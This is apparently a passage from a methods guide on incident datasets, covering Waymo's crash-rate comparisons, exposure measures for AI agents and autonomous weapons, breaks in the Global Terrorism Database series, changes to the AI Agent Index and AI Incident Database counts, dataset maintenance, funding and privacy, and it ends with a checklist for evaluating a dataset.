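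Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At the human rate, that distance would have produced about 1,023 injury crashes instead of about 182. Waymo's figures of 841 fewer crashes and an 82% reduction come from this comparison. Without the mileage, readers would see only a crash count that grows as the fleet expands.

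The result depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo adjusts the count of police-reported injury crashes upward to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The benchmark also varies by city. It is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, even though Waymo's own rates are similar (0.67 and 0.86).

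Both sides of the comparison also need the same unit. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. An analyst who compared a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make an average fleet look about 70% worse than other drivers.

The comparison excludes freeways and combines all versions of the software. It doesn't give a separate rate for deaths because Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to estimate one. It also covers only crashes, so the Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin doesn't affect the injury rate.

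Waymo has an interest in the result and chose the outcomes, the benchmark and the adjustments, so its analysis is worth checking. Waymo makes this fairly easy. The crashes come from reports it has to file with the federal road safety agency, and anyone can download the list of crashes, the mileage and the benchmark data. Outsiders have to trust Waymo about the mileage, but a small error wouldn't change the conclusion, because the reported mileage would have to be more than five times the true figure for Waymo's injury rate to match the human one.

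The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. It reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, very close to the company's own figure. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall and only 35% in San Francisco. These two figures depend partly on the researchers' judgment, because they had to decide from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They also used Waymo's mileage, so the study doesn't verify it.

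IIHS found 89 police-reportable crashes for the driverless car company Waymo, and 50 and 10 for its competitors Cruise and Zoox. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders can't tell which company's cars crash most often per mile.

### Exposure for agents and weapons

For AI agents, exposure could be the number of users, tasks, tool calls or hours of unattended work. These measures can give different trends. If an agent causes 100 incidents per million tasks in two consecutive years, but the average task grows from 10 tool calls to 40, the rate per task stays the same while the rate per tool call falls by 75%. Tool calls are a sensible measure for accidental file deletions, because each call could delete something. For harm caused by a lack of supervision, only unattended work should count.

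Companies have these usage figures but publish few of them. Public substitutes, such as the search volumes and GitHub stars in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, measure interest more than use. For deliberate misuse, even the right measure is unclear. For example, the number of voice-cloning scams per cloned voice would fall if more people made harmless clones, even if scammers robbed just as many people.

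For weapons, the number an army owns is a poor measure of exposure, because drones in storage can't hit the wrong target. The number of launches is better, and the number of launches with the autonomous function on is better still. Suppose investigators confirm 10 attacks on the wrong target by drones in autonomous mode, out of 1,000 launches in all modes. If between 5% and 50% of the launches were autonomous, the error rate is between 2% and 20%. That range is too wide to show whether the software makes more mistakes than human operators do. Atherton and McGregor ask researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, and for most agents and nearly all weapons there isn't one yet.

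### Series breaks in the Global Terrorism Database

The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks from 1970 to 2020. START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, maintains it. START's *Data Collection Methodology* describes four successive collectors:

| Attacks in | Collector | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1997 | Pinkerton Global Intelligence Service, a private security agency | As events happened |
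| 1998–March 2008 | Center for Terrorism and Intelligence Studies, with START | Mostly in retrospect |
| April 2008–October 2011 | Institute for the Study of Violent Groups | Close to real time |
| November 2011–2020 | START's own staff | Close to real time, with improved methods |

START warns that differences in attacks and casualties before and after January 1998, April 2008 and January 2012 are "at least partially explained by differences in data collection". Some news sources from 1998 to 2007 had disappeared before anyone searched them for attacks, so a drop in recorded attacks after 1997 is weak evidence that terrorism declined.

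The definition of terrorism also changed. In 2008, 17 coders reviewed every attack from 1970 to 1997 under the newer criteria and removed those that didn't qualify, such as some acts of guerrilla warfare. The review made the definition consistent but couldn't recover the lost news sources.

One field can still create a false trend. Coders mark attacks that may not have been terrorism, but START's *Frequently Asked Questions* says this code is systematically available only for attacks after 1997. Dropping the marked cases therefore removes attacks mainly from the later years, which makes terrorism appear to grow more slowly, or fall faster, than it did.

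The GTD's incident data for 1993 is missing. Pinkerton kept its records on index cards and lost that year's set in an office move, according to START's *History of the GTD*. Good Authority's *Global terrorism data show that the reach of terrorism is expanding* reports that the database team has since recovered about 15% of the cases and doubts it will ever come close to reconstructing the full set. START publishes country totals for 1993 from an old Pinkerton report instead of a partial list, so software that counts rows will show zero attacks for that year.

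Before changing methods, a builder can run the old and new ones together for a few months to measure how the change affects the count. If the old method finds 200 events and the new one finds 260 in the same months, users know the new method finds about 30% more. Without this overlap, an analyst can allow for a different baseline in each period, but can't separate better collection from a real increase that began at the same time.

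American crash reports have a similar break. Until a 2025 amendment raised the damage threshold for reporting, companies had to report even a driverless car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. A drop in reports after that could reflect the higher threshold.

### Why the AI Agent Index shrank

The first AI Agent Index had 67 systems and the second has 30. This 55% drop does not show that the number of agents fell, since companies were releasing them at a growing rate that year.

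The difference comes from the rules for including agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, most of the 67 systems in the first edition specialized in software engineering or using computers, and others were for research or robotics. The second edition, which its researchers describe as "a revision rather than a reiteration", excludes agents that only write code and adds tests of public interest and company size.

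Comparing percentages between the two editions has the same problem. If a larger share of agents in the second edition had published safety tests, this could be because the new rules favor big companies. A fair comparison would apply one edition's rules to both years, or follow only the products that appear in both.

Release dates within one edition are better evidence of growth. About half of the systems in the first edition came out in the second half of 2024, and 24 of the 30 in the second were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Even these dates overstate growth somewhat, because a list of current products leaves out older ones that companies have withdrawn.

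### Growth in AI incident counts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. In January 2026, Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) gave 346 for 2025. The totals differ because editors keep adding incidents from past years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the figures for past years keep changing.

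In any download, there has been less time to add entries for the latest year than for the year before, so growth looks smaller than it is. A fairer comparison uses counts taken at the same age, for example the 2024 count as of April 2025 and the 2025 count as of April 2026.

Readers can also follow the database by when editors added incidents. Atherton publishes the range of new ID numbers every three months. The figure for February to April 2026 comes from the gap between the ranges for the periods before and after.

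| Added in | New incident IDs |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |

The jump in the last period is partly due to the Kosovo search described earlier, which accounts for at least 15 of the 148 new IDs on Atherton's list. The same batch includes a scam dated January 2020. Booth reports that Atherton told TIME the longer-term rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

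The OECD monitor's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, with a recent average above 300, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. But the OECD (2025) notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure safety, because its denominator is news coverage, and more stories about chip makers' share prices would lower it even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

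Shares of incident types can mislead in the same way. MIT reports that the proportion of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. If such failures rose from 60 out of 100 incidents to 90 out of 300, their share would halve even though their number rose by 50%. Over a similar period, incidents involving systems that generate images, voices or video grew to about half of those reported. These tools have become much cheaper and more convincing, so some of the growth in scams and fake videos is very probably real. We can't tell from the counts how much of it is real, or whether AI causes more harm each time someone uses it.

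New laws and court cases will make incident counts from the next few years even harder to compare. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), AI Incident Database founder McGregor explains that companies avoid keeping records of harm because plaintiffs could obtain them in a lawsuit. A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9333, would create a path to federal incident reporting. If it passes, the number of known incidents could jump without any change in the actual number.

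### Keeping the dataset up to date

A dataset that people cite should have dated releases, each with a frozen copy, or snapshot, so that readers can recompute a published figure after the live data has changed. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to note the date of any snapshot used in an audit, and to check the live record before changing that record.

Maintainers also need to preserve their sources. The AI Incident Database stores the text of each report, and its editors may remove advertisements and menus but must not paraphrase or "improve" the story. When a page converts badly to text, they should keep the original file so that another editor can check the result.

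A change log shows readers why figures changed. ACLED publishes a table of planned improvements and known gaps, organized by country and period. The table lists the loss of data from a key partner in Benin in June 2025, so someone who sees fewer events in Benin after that month can find a possible reason there.

An editor's note can serve the same purpose within a single record. Atherton and McGregor recommend brief notes for decisions that a later editor couldn't easily reconstruct, such as an unusual date or a dispute about whether AI was involved. Editors should also leave a note whenever they change which events an incident covers.

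Merging duplicate entries requires particular care because editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface. Software suggests possible duplicates by comparing names, so it can also suggest merging a parent company with its subsidiary. Merges also change incident counts. If the database lists a company under two spellings, with 40 incidents under one and 25 under the other, merging them gives the company 65 incidents, although nothing new has happened. Researchers who count incidents by company should therefore record the date they downloaded the data. Old links keep working after a merge because the retired ID redirects to the surviving entry.

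When the coding rules change, the builder has to decide whether to recode old records. START recoded everything. Atherton and McGregor apply their current guide to new records and to old ones that editors are actively revising, and leave broader cleanup to planned projects. An editor who opens an old incident to fix something else doesn't have to research which AI systems it involved. This saves a lot of work, but the AI systems field will be blank more often for older incidents, so a chart of incidents by type of system may exaggerate growth. If the builder can't recode every old record, the codebook should list which fields are complete and from what date.

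Readers need a public way to report mistakes, and the log should show what the builder changed in response. Records of products and weapons go out of date. A builder can give each record a "last checked" date, mark it as unverified after a year without a check, and mark it as discontinued when the maker withdraws the product. Deleting the record instead would make it look as if fewer products and weapons had existed in earlier years than actually did.

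### Who pays and who can see the data

Maintaining a dataset costs money every year, but grants often pay for a single project. Four foreign ministries supported SIPRI's one-year study, and its weapons dataset still dates from 2017. Readers should know that governments negotiating over autonomous weapons helped pay for the evidence, although this doesn't mean the ministries influenced the coding.

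The Global Terrorism Database has received funding from several US government departments and from the German and British foreign ministries. It ends in 2020 because it lost its funding for data collection partway through 2021. START says its researchers make all decisions about data collection independently. The database's exclusion of terrorism by states could benefit its government funders, but it predates their involvement. Pinkerton had already limited the definition to non-state attackers when it was collecting data to assess risks for American businesses.

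Violence can also seem to decline in a place only because the organizations that reported it lost funding. ACLED's *The Raleigh Report* (2025) describes how many local sources in conflict zones scaled down or closed in early 2025 after abrupt changes in the aid sector. Hart's *Assessing Challenges* (2026) discusses how ACLED is adapting its data collection to funding constraints and to competition from datasets made with AI.

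Restricted access makes errors harder to find. Anyone could once access ACLED's data without registering. Now most users get only totals by area and period, while users with research access get data on individual events after a 12-month delay. Totals are enough for many purposes, but nobody can use them to repeat Eck's check of individual events against their sources. START lets researchers download its data but prohibits them from republishing it without permission, even in the archives journals keep so that others can check results.

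The AI Incident Database is free to download, and its hosting costs rose sharply in December 2025. In *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), its founder invites sponsorship from companies that sell AI safety and compliance services. Sponsors would get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database", which could range from suggesting a search feature to shaping the inclusion rule. These companies may sell more when AI looks dangerous, so they may prefer a longer list of incidents, while AI developers would prefer a shorter one. Either kind of sponsor is acceptable if the keeper publishes its name and requests and gives it no say over individual records.

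### People named in records

An incident record can affect a victim for years. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to describe the harmed group first, for example "elderly scam victims", and to add a name only if it materially improves the record. Editors may name a politician in a deepfake or a plaintiff who has gone public, but they normally shouldn't name a pensioner whose name happened to appear in a local paper.

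This is hard to apply in practice. Titles in the database's May to July 2026 batch, which predates the current guide, name a father who lost his money in a scam and a man who attempted suicide. Atherton notes that editors may revise titles later, but a frozen snapshot would still contain the old ones. Builders can avoid this problem by keeping private people's names out of the public files from the start, and storing them separately if coders need them to match records. People accused of something also need protection. START warns users not to infer from an entry that anyone connected with an attack was convicted.

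### Judging a dataset in an hour

The most useful check is to open records and follow their links. Ten random records are enough to reveal a bad dataset, but they can't confirm that a dataset is good, because even if all ten are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 26%.

| Minutes | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Read the inclusion rule and apply it to two cases you know | You can't tell whether they qualify |
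| 5 | Find out who keeps the data, who pays and who can see the records | No funder named, or only totals available |
| 20 | Compare ten random records with their sources | Dead links, or vendors' claims entered as facts |
| 10 | Search for five cases that should be there | Several are missing, all from one language or region |
| 5 | Look at how the dataset marks empty fields | "Unknown" and "no" share a code |
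| 5 | Look for a test of agreement between coders on the field you need | Only an average across all fields |
| 5 | Read the change log next to a chart of records per year | A jump in the year the rules or staff changed |
| 5 | Find the exposure behind any rate or safety claim | A ranking of companies by number of incidents |
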